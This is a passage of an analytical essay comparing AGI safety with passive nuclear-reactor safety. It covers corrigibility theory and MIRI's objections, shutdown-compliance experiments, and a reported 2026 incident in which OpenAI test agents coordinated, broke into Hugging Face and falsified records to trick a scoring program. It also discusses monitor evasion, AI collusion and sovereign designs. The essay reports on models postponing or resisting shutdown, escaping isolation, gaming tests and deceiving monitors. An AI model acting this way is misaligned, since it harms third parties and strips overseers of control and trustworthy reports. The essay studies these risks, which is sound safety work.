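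Christiano thinks a corrigible AI would be like somebody walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes on either side lead back to the path. He compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. Corrigibility of this kind is the closest equivalent in the AGI debate to the passive safety of a reactor whose rising temperature slows its own chain reaction.

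In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making this disposition the AI's only overriding goal. Their AI would try above all to help a chosen person or group understand, correct and control it. In one example, an AI whose owner speaks only English learns the language so that its owner can correct it in words. It does so only when it has energy to spare, tells the owner, and offers to try to forget English if learning it was a mistake.

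They hypothesize that such an AI would become more corrigible over time. They propose testing this on language models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but report no results. Harms, who works at MIRI, is unsure whether the pull towards corrigibility would be stronger than the forces against it. Wilbin, summarizing an interview with him, calls the strategy high-risk and says that Harms would much rather stop the race to superintelligence.

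A simple equation shows what they are hoping for. Let an AI's error measure how far it is from perfect corrigibility, with 0 meaning none, and suppose that every round of retraining or self-modification changes it as follows:

next error = (1 − c) × error + d,

where c is the fraction of the existing error that the AI helps to remove and d is the new error that the round introduces. Let d be 0.01 and the starting error 0.10. Suppose also that the AI stops cooperating if its error exceeds 0.50.

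With c = 0.2, the error falls to 0.09 after one round and 0.082 after two, and it approaches 0.05. It stays at that level because the AI then removes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 in each round, exactly as much as the round adds. The AI doesn't need to eliminate this remaining error. With c = 0, nothing removes the errors, and the total reaches 0.50 after 40 rounds.

Even with c = 0.2, a single change that added more than 0.45 would push the AI past the limit, just as a large slip of a control rod can overwhelm a reactor's feedback. Christiano makes the same exception for drift large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself.

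Much of the correction c might come from people, whereas a reactor's feedback works without them. The AI that Potham and Harms describe asks for advice before doing anything irreversible or ambiguous, and helps its operators find its flaws. If the operators are absent, or can't understand what it shows them, c may fall towards zero. The part of c that depends on operators would be supervision, so only the part that the AI can do alone could be passive.

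Some errors may also go uncorrected because they affect the AI's idea of what a flaw is. Suppose the AI fails to recognise one tenth of the new error, or 0.001 a round. The visible error then settles at 0.045, but the hidden error keeps growing and takes the total past 0.50 after about 450 rounds. An AGI that rewrote itself many times a day could reach that point in weeks.

The last principle on Yudkowsky's list is similar. It describes an AI that understands corrigibility well enough to invent safeguards its designers forgot. His fictional engineers find this elegant but wouldn't put it into an AI they had to build quickly, because it is much harder to pin down than the other principles. Christiano reports Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might apply such a principle sensibly while it is weaker than people, then draw extreme conclusions from it as it becomes smarter. Christiano doubts this because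 he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than to be a rule it reconsiders. But he grants that an AI that learns corrigibility from examples could still fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that the learned disposition doesn't adequately protect against this.

### MIRI's objection

MIRI believes that c would get smaller as an AI became more intelligent. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints its argument from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. An AI that wants to fill the world with titanium cubes has a reason to keep that goal, since there will be fewer cubes if the goal changes. People would likewise refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder.

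MIRI also argues that intelligence is largely the ability to get around obstacles. An AI that can find an unexpected solution to an engineering problem will tend to find unexpected ways around its developers' restrictions, because both take the same kind of thinking. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural" in this sense. It expects that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably undermine one or both.

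If an AI actively protected its flaws, c would be negative. With c = −0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the error passes 0.50 after 12 rounds. This is like a reactor in which heat speeds up the reaction.

Christiano answers that the argument assumes an AI with a goal of its own that its overseer might want to change. An AI that cares about the overseer's present wishes has no reason to protect its goals if the overseer doesn't want it to. He thinks such an AI is fairly easy to build, because predicting that people dislike being misled is much easier than inventing a way to mislead them. MIRI replies in effect that developers would instead get an AI with habits that looked corrigible in training but led it to pursue something else once it was more powerful.

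In a comment on Yudkowsky's challenge, Christiano explains why training might still keep one kind of AI from turning into the other. If a household robot breaks a valuable vase and confesses, its owner is satisfied. The owner is displeased if the robot clears up the pieces without saying anything, and more displeased if it hides them badly. But if it buys an identical vase and lies convincingly, the owner notices nothing and gives it the highest rating. Small steps from honesty towards deception therefore get worse ratings, which would push the robot back towards honesty.

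The same example shows the danger, since a robot that reaches successful deception is rewarded for staying there. Christiano doesn't think the gap between honesty and successful deception gives developers a reliable training method. Another commenter suggests that the principles on Yudkowsky's list could widen the gap. Low impact, for instance, makes an elaborate deception harder, because the robot would have to change many things to carry it out. The commenter mainly worries that a robot might be able to move gradually from honesty to deception without its ratings ever falling by much.

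Critics also doubt that MIRI's mathematics describes real minds. Its models assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and one commenter points out that people, companies, countries and language models don't behave like that, partly because thinking takes energy. A defender answers that these are still the best theorems available, and that nobody threw out Newton's theory of gravity because it had gaps. Another critic replies that physicists know where Newton's theory stops working, but nobody knows this about utility theory. The critics persuade me that MIRI is too confident, though even an agent that only roughly pursues goals has some reason to protect them.

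MIRI also doesn't think that tests on a weak AI can establish whether a powerful one would keep its safety properties. If you made your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town, you would learn little about what he would do with an army, because he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up.

### Theory and experiments since 2025

Later theorists have tried to build agents that avoid the 2015 failures. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward summed over time can meet all five original requirements in every environment. Roughly, an agent will tamper with its reward if shutting down earns nothing and tampering earns more than twice the best honest result.

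Nayebi's agent therefore has five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. He sets the weights so that the lower goals can't outweigh the higher ones. Suppose deferring has a weight of 1 and scores +1 if the agent waits for permission and −1 if it doesn't, while the task has a weight of 0.01 and scores between −10 and 10. Going ahead without permission then loses 2 points and can gain at most 0.2 on the task. Unlike the indifferent agent, this agent has a reason to preserve the switch.

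Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that create copies of themselves, and shows that the chance of a violation remains bounded if the agent learns its goals with small errors. For an AGI, however, keeping those errors small is most of the difficulty. In the one-step version, the learned goals have to stay close to the intended ones in every possible history, including situations the developers never thought of. He acknowledges that covering enough cases in training is still an unsolved problem.

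His proof that the agent benefits people also assumes that they are vigilant, meaning they switch it off whenever they expect its action to be worse than stopping. So part of the agent's safety depends on the person who answers it, even though the agent reliably waits for the answer.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that somebody has tampered with will ever become incorrigible. This doesn't rule out checking particular designs, and he describes a way to check an agent's behaviour over a limited period. But an AGI that wanted to keep its successors safe might have to pass up more capable designs because it couldn't check them. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to provide a method for converting any goal into one that makes the agent accept updates, even if the agent knows that it exists and that people may change it.

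Experiments on current models mostly test whether they obey a request to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recordings of programming work, then asked seven models to continue. The models could check a digital signature to confirm whether a request came from the operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from real developers.

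Averages can hide large differences between settings. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9 percent of the time on the first set of tasks and 11.7 percent on the second. This is a small example of how new situations can erode a safety property, because the model was the same and both sets consisted of computer work.

Doubts about who sent the request explain only some of the failures. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a shutdown request and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. Nearly a fifth of the failures in these sessions look more like confusion, because the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

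An AI that obeys every request to stop has a different weakness, which is that attackers can stop it with fake requests. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid fake stop requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. Rivals of an AGI carrying out a pivotal act would have a strong motive to send it fake requests, so it would have to keep them from using its off switch while still letting its operators use it.

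These tests provide little evidence about whether an AI would maintain the switch. None of the models could rewrite itself or build a successor, and a tendency to finish work before stopping doesn't necessarily mean a tendency to disable the button. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues more generally that experiments on shutdown resistance show that it is possible but not that it is common.

People also disagree about why models resist shutdown. When Palisade Research reported that models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, the researcher Neel Nanda investigated and concluded, according to a commenter on MIRI's argument, that they were basically confused about their instructions. A Palisade employee replied that some models still resisted when told explicitly which instruction took priority. Models resisted more often when the instruction was in the part of the prompt reserved for developers,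 where it should have had more authority.

### Whether self-maintenance is passive

An AGI that maintained its own safety could be passive under the IAEA's definition, however much work this took, because it would notice and correct any drift in its aims without outside help.

An AGI that had to keep itself safe would be both the hazard and the only safeguard against it. Whatever made it want the wrong thing might also stop it from noticing the problem or wanting to fix it.

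In EBR-II, the core that produced the dangerous heat also slowed the reaction by expanding as it got hotter. No surge in power could stop the hot metal from expanding. But an AGI's willingness to correct itself is learned, so a round of training that changes its aims could change that willingness too, and so could the AGI if it can edit itself.

Suppose an AGI's aims have a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong each year, and a separate safeguard fails to catch the problem 1 percent of the time. The chance of an uncaught failure is then 0.01 percent a year. If half the faults that corrupt the aims also disable the safeguard, the chance rises to about 0.5 percent, fifty times as high. Making the safeguard more reliable in the other half of cases would hardly help.

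In their lists of principles, Yudkowsky and Kulveit both try to separate the safeguard from the system it checks. Yudkowsky wants one part of the AI to make plans and a separate part to check whether they have long-range effects. The checker should answer only yes or no, and the planner shouldn't be able to use its answers to improve the plan. He would let the checker be somewhat more intelligent than the planner because it doesn't propose anything itself. Kulveit's watchdogs would be entirely outside the AI. Such a safeguard could still run without people, much as an automatic trip releases a reactor's control rods.

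The independence of a component that questions the AGI's planner would depend on how developers built it. If the two were trained on the same data, they might have the same blind spots, and if they shared memory, one act of self-modification could change both. A simple watchdog would be easier to keep separate, but a much more intelligent AGI might find dangerous behaviour that the watchdog didn't recognise. If developers made the watchdog intelligent enough to keep up, they would also need a reason to trust its aims.

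## Human supervision of a running AGI

A safeguard that depends on a supervisor is active under the four-part test, because it needs human input during the accident. Pilots and power-station crews prevent accidents this way, and people might also keep a pivotal AGI safe by supervising it, but the AGI would not then be passively safe.

For this to work, the supervisors have to be quick enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < grace period.

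Supervisors also have to recognise harm. The human in the off-switch game answers at once but can still do damage by answering wrongly.

The grace period starts when something goes wrong, which may be well before anyone can see it. If a fault does irreversible harm after ten hours and shows no sign for the first nine, the staff have one hour to notice it, decide what to do and act.

### How much time a pivotal AGI might allow

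Suppose the nanomachines that destroy GPUs can copy themselves. The AGI releases 1,000 of them, they turn out to attack people as well, and people could still clean up as many as a million. The machines have to multiply a thousandfold before they are out of control, which takes about ten doublings:

grace period ≈ doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ doubling time × 10.

If the machines double once a day, people have ten days. If they double every hour, people have ten hours, and if they double every ten minutes, 100 minutes. Better preparation adds surprisingly little. People who could clean up ten million machines instead of one million would gain 3.3 doublings, or 33 minutes at the fastest rate. (Nobody knows whether such machines are possible or how fast they would multiply.)

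In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a misaligned AGI whose machines spread unnoticed and then kill everybody at the same moment. The first sign of trouble comes when the grace period is already over, which leaves no time to respond. This assumes that the AGI makes no revealing mistake. A less capable or less careful AGI might leave signs for weeks, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

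### What automation does to the people watching it

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at supervising machines. Designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Even highly motivated people can't pay useful attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

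Taking over is hard because an operator who once ran the plant by hand loses skill after years of watching a computer do it, and has to step in just when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later operators would never have. An AGI's supervisors would lack such skills from the start, since nobody has ever built world-changing nanomachines by hand.

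Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. An engineer called in at night to deal with a misbehaving AGI would need at least as long, and that would take up a large part of a 100-minute grace period.

An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody notices the fault getting worse until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a misaligned AGI would have a reason to hide its failures.

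She gives a rule for deciding when to rely on people. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure takes only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

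By this rule, supervision could be enough for an AGI carrying out a pivotal act if its mistakes unfold over days and the supervisors understand them, but not if its mistakes become irreversible in seconds.

Developers might slow the AGI down so that people can supervise it. Bainbridge notes that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Suppose a pivotal act involves 10,000 important decisions and each takes ten minutes to review. One team working around the clock would need 69 days, and ten teams would need a week. Both are short compared with the two years in which Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up, so slowness alone doesn't rule out supervision. But slowing the AGI down helps only with decisions that can be delayed, and decisions about machines already released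 into the world may be too urgent to review.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which looks back at Bainbridge's paper, objects to treating the variability of human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the usual solutions in human factors would work without that variability. People sometimes rescue a system by improvising when the written procedure fails, so operators are more than the source of error that Bainbridge's account can make them seem. But they need some idea of how the system works to do this, and an AGI's supervisors may not have one.

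### Whether people could recognise the harm

According to Bainbridge, plants often use a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the job, then give a human the "impossible task" of judging the computer's decisions.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in points 29 and 30 of *AGI Ruin*. In point 29, he says that people can't determine whether an AGI's outputs will have good consequences by inspecting the outputs, because the consequences depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. In point 30, he adds that any pivotal act people can't perform today must rely on something the AGI knows and they don't. At the least, it knows that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. He concludes that people won't be able to work out everything else those actions will do.

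This conclusion doesn't always follow. A chess player may miss a winning move and still see why it wins once somebody points it out, because the player knew the rules and only failed to search far enough. A plan that is hard to find for the same reason is easier to check than to produce. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger when the plan depends on facts that the checkers don't know.

He gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws they have never heard of. They could build it, run it and feel the cold air, but they wouldn't learn from this that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer, which the engineers who introduced them didn't know either. Nanomachines designed by an AGI would probably be more like the air conditioner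 than the multiplication.

Supervisors can also look for conduct that the system has no good reason to engage in, so they don't always have to foresee consequences. If an AI is supposed to be working alone on a computer with no internet access, one message from an outside server is enough to justify stopping it, even if nobody understands its plan. This works less well for a pivotal AGI, because its job includes actions that would be alarming in any other system. For example, the release of nanomachines isn't itself a warning sign if the developers have authorised it.

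Other AIs could help with the checking. Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent AIs might cooperate against people. For instance, an AI that designs nanomachines could promise the AI that checks them a share of the universe in return for approval. He says that this requires AIs that can verify each other's promises, and that human-level intelligences can't do so. A weaker checker would be less able to make such a bargain but easier to fool.

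### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability that included many impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the test's scoring program.

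OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which they linked to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
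| 5 July | Signs that somebody had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | Traced the attack to OpenAI's agents and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to connect it with its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

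On 27 June, even after correctly linking the suspicious activity to the agents, the responders saw no need to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing and failing to act on several such signs.

The response was also slow. On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security-monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but it then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

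The attack on Hugging Face had died down a week before the alert of 19 July, for reasons unrelated to supervision. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the agents' runs ending. All the main coordinators they identified had finished by the morning of 12 July. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents trick the scoring program.

These delays don't show how quickly people could respond if they tried their hardest. OpenAI had left several of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, and nobody thought they were supervising a system that could end the world. The developers of a pivotal AGI would presumably watch it more closely. But the AGI would also be much more capable than these agents, which had caused an outage by overloading a shared service and left a record of their discussions.

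Both companies could also recover. Hugging Face replaced the credentials that the agents had stolen, and OpenAI began rebuilding the affected cluster. Nobody could undo the copying of private code and data, but people were still able to investigate and repair other damage. If an AGI carrying out a pivotal act made a comparable mistake, there might be nobody left to do that.

### Faster alarms

OpenAI has since relied more heavily on automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions as it works. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it now requires these monitors in all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, it also requires them whenever the model uses tools in ordinary work.

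Under its new procedure, the monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. That allows an hour in total, plus the time it takes to carry out the pause. On 19 July, it took more than five hours just to decide and begin to act.

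An hour is still a long time for these agents. During the attack, one agent hesitated because it thought it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Waiting for approval therefore makes an agent safer only if it knows whose approval counts.

OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a one-hour response would have easily met the timing condition. This is the best evidence that people can supervise today's agents, but the test was retrospective. When OpenAI reviewed its models' past behaviour, it improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of misconduct that had occurred in the attack, so an unfamiliar kind might be harder to catch. People would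 also have had to act on the alert, and when people received an alert on 27 June, they let the test continue.

Frequent false alarms make that mistake more likely. Suppose an AGI takes 100,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and a monitor catches 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 100 false alarms a day and about one real one. If each alarm took 30 minutes to check, the staff would spend about 50 hours a day on false alarms, and they would soon expect every alarm to be false. If they paused the AGI whenever they were unsure, it might stop dozens of times a day.

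OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown follows Bainbridge's rule for fast failures. It would also replace a human supervisor with an automatic safeguard, so people would no longer have to act at the moment of danger.

### AIs that help people check

The investigation of the attack is a good test of how much AI can help human checkers. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. Even at an average of 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each record, or about 32 years of full-time work for all of them. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the three investigators produced their account after six days at OpenAI's offices. The computing cost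 about $400,000.

Wijk and colleagues say that the investigation would have been infeasible in that time without AI. But they found their AI assistants unreliable, because the assistants made errors that the investigators missed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

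GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Supervisors who rely on AI assistants to check an AGI would need an independent reason to trust the assistants, especially if the same developer made the assistants and the AGI.

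The agents had at least made little effort to hide their actions from people, and often wrote openly about what they were doing. About 7 percent of the records contained falsified actions. The falsifications that the investigators found were small experiments, and where the agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, their aim was to deceive the automatic scoring program. A misaligned AGI that expected people to stop it would have more reason to mislead them, and might leave its plans out of the reasoning they could read.

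Developers could make this worse by training the AGI against the monitor. Yudkowsky argues in point 27 that training a system to avoid a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He doesn't estimate the proportions, which would matter a great deal in practice. Fewer alarms after such training wouldn't give supervisors good evidence that the AGI had become safer.

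### Pausing after an incident

After the July attack, OpenAI also ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, on 25 July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller experiments.

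In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to break out of the new defences and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. The second incident suggests that the repairs during the first pause were incomplete.

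These pauses were closer to maintenance than to supervision. OpenAI stopped the models, tested the safeguards and repaired them before starting again, much as operators do at a power station during a planned outage. This is useful when the danger comes from the next run, and it is possible because training can be paused and resumed later. A pivotal AGI might be more like an aircraft in flight, which Bainbridge gives as an example of a system that operators have to stabilise because they can't simply shut it down.

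It is also hard to know when a pause has lasted long enough. The September pause lasted 11 days. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including finding which parts of training caused it, could take weeks or months. In 11 days, OpenAI may have learned enough to secure its computers but not how to make its models less inclined to break out of them.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the company's new offline training environments and its use of its strongest models to test them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests had found no way of getting online that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. The word "trivially" means this conclusion doesn't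 rule out routes that a more capable system could find. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The day before, METR and Redwood had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. If an AGI found such a weakness first, its supervisors might receive no alarm, in which case a rule giving them 30 minutes to respond wouldn't help.

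## Proposed designs that would run without intervention

If supervisors can't catch a pivotal AGI's mistakes in time, its developers could look for a design that doesn't need supervisors. Researchers have suggested several. Each removes some kind of human intervention but requires people to do something else, sometimes before anyone switches the system on and sometimes years after it has finished.

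### A sovereign that does what people would want

A sovereign, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement and doesn't defer to operators. Yudkowsky described one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those improved wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and wants to help gives him box B.

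In point 24 of MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that people could safely let such a sovereign optimize "all the future galaxies" even though it wouldn't accept any human attempt to stop it. Anyone who tried would, by assumption, be making a mistake like Fred's, so the design needs no off switch, inspections or monitoring. It resembles inherent safety because its developers have removed the hazard of an AI with the wrong aims instead of adding a safeguard against it. The sovereign could also stay in place and permanently keep other people from building a lethal AGI.

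All of the human work has to happen before launch, and it has to succeed the first time. Yudkowsky thinks this is "far out of reach for our first try". He means that developers couldn't write these values in code or teach them to an AI on the first try. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so an AI that learned perfectly from their ratings would learn the errors too. Training an AI towards a goal also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal. His example is that natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but humans still invented contraception.

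A wrong goal is also harder to discover than a wrong belief. If an AI believes that the diamond is in box A, it can open the box and find out. Suppose its developers wanted people to be happy, but it learned to make people say they are happy. It sees more and more people saying so, and nothing it observes gives it a reason to change its goal.

The sovereign's developers could tell it how to find out what people value instead of listing everything themselves. It could then correct its own mistakes about human psychology, just as it corrects its mistakes about diamonds. This would make the developers' task smaller, but they would still have to specify whose wishes count, how far to extrapolate them and what to do when they conflict. If those instructions are wrong, the AI will follow them more and more accurately as it learns.

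The developers might therefore want to keep an off switch for the first few years. Yudkowsky warns against mixing the two approaches, because it can confuse people about whether alignment is difficult. They might say that the AI will accept correction, so it needn't share our values exactly, and then say that it will accept correction because it shares our values. An AI has no reason to listen to people if it is certain it knows what they want, as the robot can be in the off-switch game.

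A single check before launch would fit the design better, because nobody would have to supervise the AI afterwards. The AI could forecast what it would do in its first century, and a panel could cancel the launch if the forecast looked terrible. However, the panel would depend on a forecast from the system it was judging, and a misaligned AI would have a strong incentive to make the forecast attractive.

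A sovereign may still be possible. Yudkowsky says that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. He objects that developers don't have that textbook and won't get a second attempt if they get a sovereign wrong.

### An AGI that does one job and stops

A task-based AGI carries out limited orders from its users. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasts it with a sovereign. In the paper's example, the AGI should paint every car pink but not go on to fill everywhere it can reach with pink cars.

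Giving an AGI a goal that it can finish is harder than it sounds. Suppose it scores 1 point if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Carrying a few buckets of water gives a 99 percent chance of success, and posting armed guards around the cauldron afterwards raises that to 99.9 percent. An AGI that maximizes its expected score will post the guards. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, both plans qualify, so the developers also need to give it a reason to choose the more modest one.

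*Task (AI goal)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an agent can't keep fulfilling better by putting in more and more effort. It adds that a limited goal doesn't make the whole AI limited. Some process inside the AI might still try to improve its use of memory "as far as possible", with no natural stopping point.

A limited job may also need only limited powers. Yudkowsky says in *Limited AGI* that developers should follow the principle "don't run the search", so that the AI never looks for dangerous options and nobody has to trust it to reject them. He sees two obstacles. Developers would have to stop the AGI from seeking more power in many parts of its work, and dangerous skills tend to come with the useful ones.

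An AGI that stops early has less time to go wrong. Suppose it has a 0.01 percent chance of going badly wrong each day. The total chance is about 0.3 percent over 30 days and about 97 percent over a century. An AGI doing a short job therefore needs much less maintenance than a permanent guardian, and it can ask its users about anything ambiguous while it works.

The users of a task-based AGI still have to choose the task, and they could choose a bad one. They are tempted to misuse their unusual power every time they give an order, whereas the people who build a sovereign have such power mainly while they are building it.

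### Who keeps the GPUs from coming back

If the task is to destroy the world's GPUs, the AGI can finish it and shut down, but manufacturers can then make more. Suppose a lethal AGI needs a million GPUs, and the surviving factories can produce 200,000 a month. A rival could have enough in five months. If the AGI destroys the factories as well, and they take three years to rebuild, the delay grows to three years and five months.

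Even that may be too optimistic, because researchers could keep improving their algorithms. If each year they halved the number of chips needed, after three years a rival would need only 125,000, which the rebuilt factories could make in about 19 days. More generally, Yudkowsky expects in *AGI Ruin* that weaker and weaker groups will become able to destroy the world as hardware and software improve.

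The original definition of a pivotal act, which requires a large positive difference a billion years later, seems to exclude a delay like this. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes people for stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a delay can count if people also have a plan for using it. If humanity has a second plan that will succeed as long as everyone survives for six years, a six-year delay is enough. Otherwise the delay has to last until people find a permanent solution, such as learning how to build a safe sovereign.

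A pivotal act that only delays other developers is therefore like a grace period in a nuclear plant. It can be very valuable, but anyone who calls the result safe should say how long the protection lasts and what people will do before it ends.

One way to extend it is to leave the AGI running to destroy new chips. That gives up the main advantage of a bounded task and brings back the need to keep a powerful AGI safe for decades. Running it again every three years would avoid continuous operation but would repeat the risk. Yudkowsky thinks a developer who could avoid near-certain disaster could probably reduce the chance of killing a billion people to below 5 percent. At 5 percent a run, ten runs over thirty years would carry a total risk of about 40 percent.

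The AGI could instead leave behind simple machines that hunt for GPUs and are almost impossible to eradicate. The machines would need a fixed definition of a GPU, and engineers would soon design chips that fell outside it. Somebody would then have to update the machines, which would require control over them. If nobody could update them, nobody could recall them either, even if they started destroying the computers that run hospitals.

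People could also enforce a ban themselves, but some countries might refuse to let anyone monitor their computers. In the comments on *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky wonders whether AI drones would kill the leaders who objected, and whether such a "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. This enforcement needs police, inspectors and a government that can keep them honest, and an AGI that had shut itself down years before couldn't help with it.

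A more hopeful plan is to use the time for research. In the older definition's example, an AGI uploads human researchers by copying their minds into computers, and the uploads could then spend decades or centuries working on alignment. Sceptics answer that a computer able to run a human mind could also run an AI at least as capable, so the dangerous systems would probably be built first. A developer might avoid this problem by having the AGI build the computers secretly and use them only for uploads, but people would then have to guard those computers until the research was finished.

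A task-based AGI can be passively safe against the risks of its own continued operation if it really shuts down. After that, the world depends on people for protection from the next AGI.

### An AI that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act in the world. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. People ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

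Scientist AI differs from a chatbot in how it treats what people write. If thousands of web pages claim that a medicine works, a system trained to imitate text will tend to repeat the claim. Scientist AI is meant to treat the pages as evidence that people made the claim, look for reasons they might have made it, and estimate separately whether the medicine works.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose that it considers two theories about a new chemical. It gives the first a 90 percent probability, and that theory predicts a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. The second has a probability of 10 percent and predicts a 30 percent chance of disaster. The combined estimate is

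0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031,

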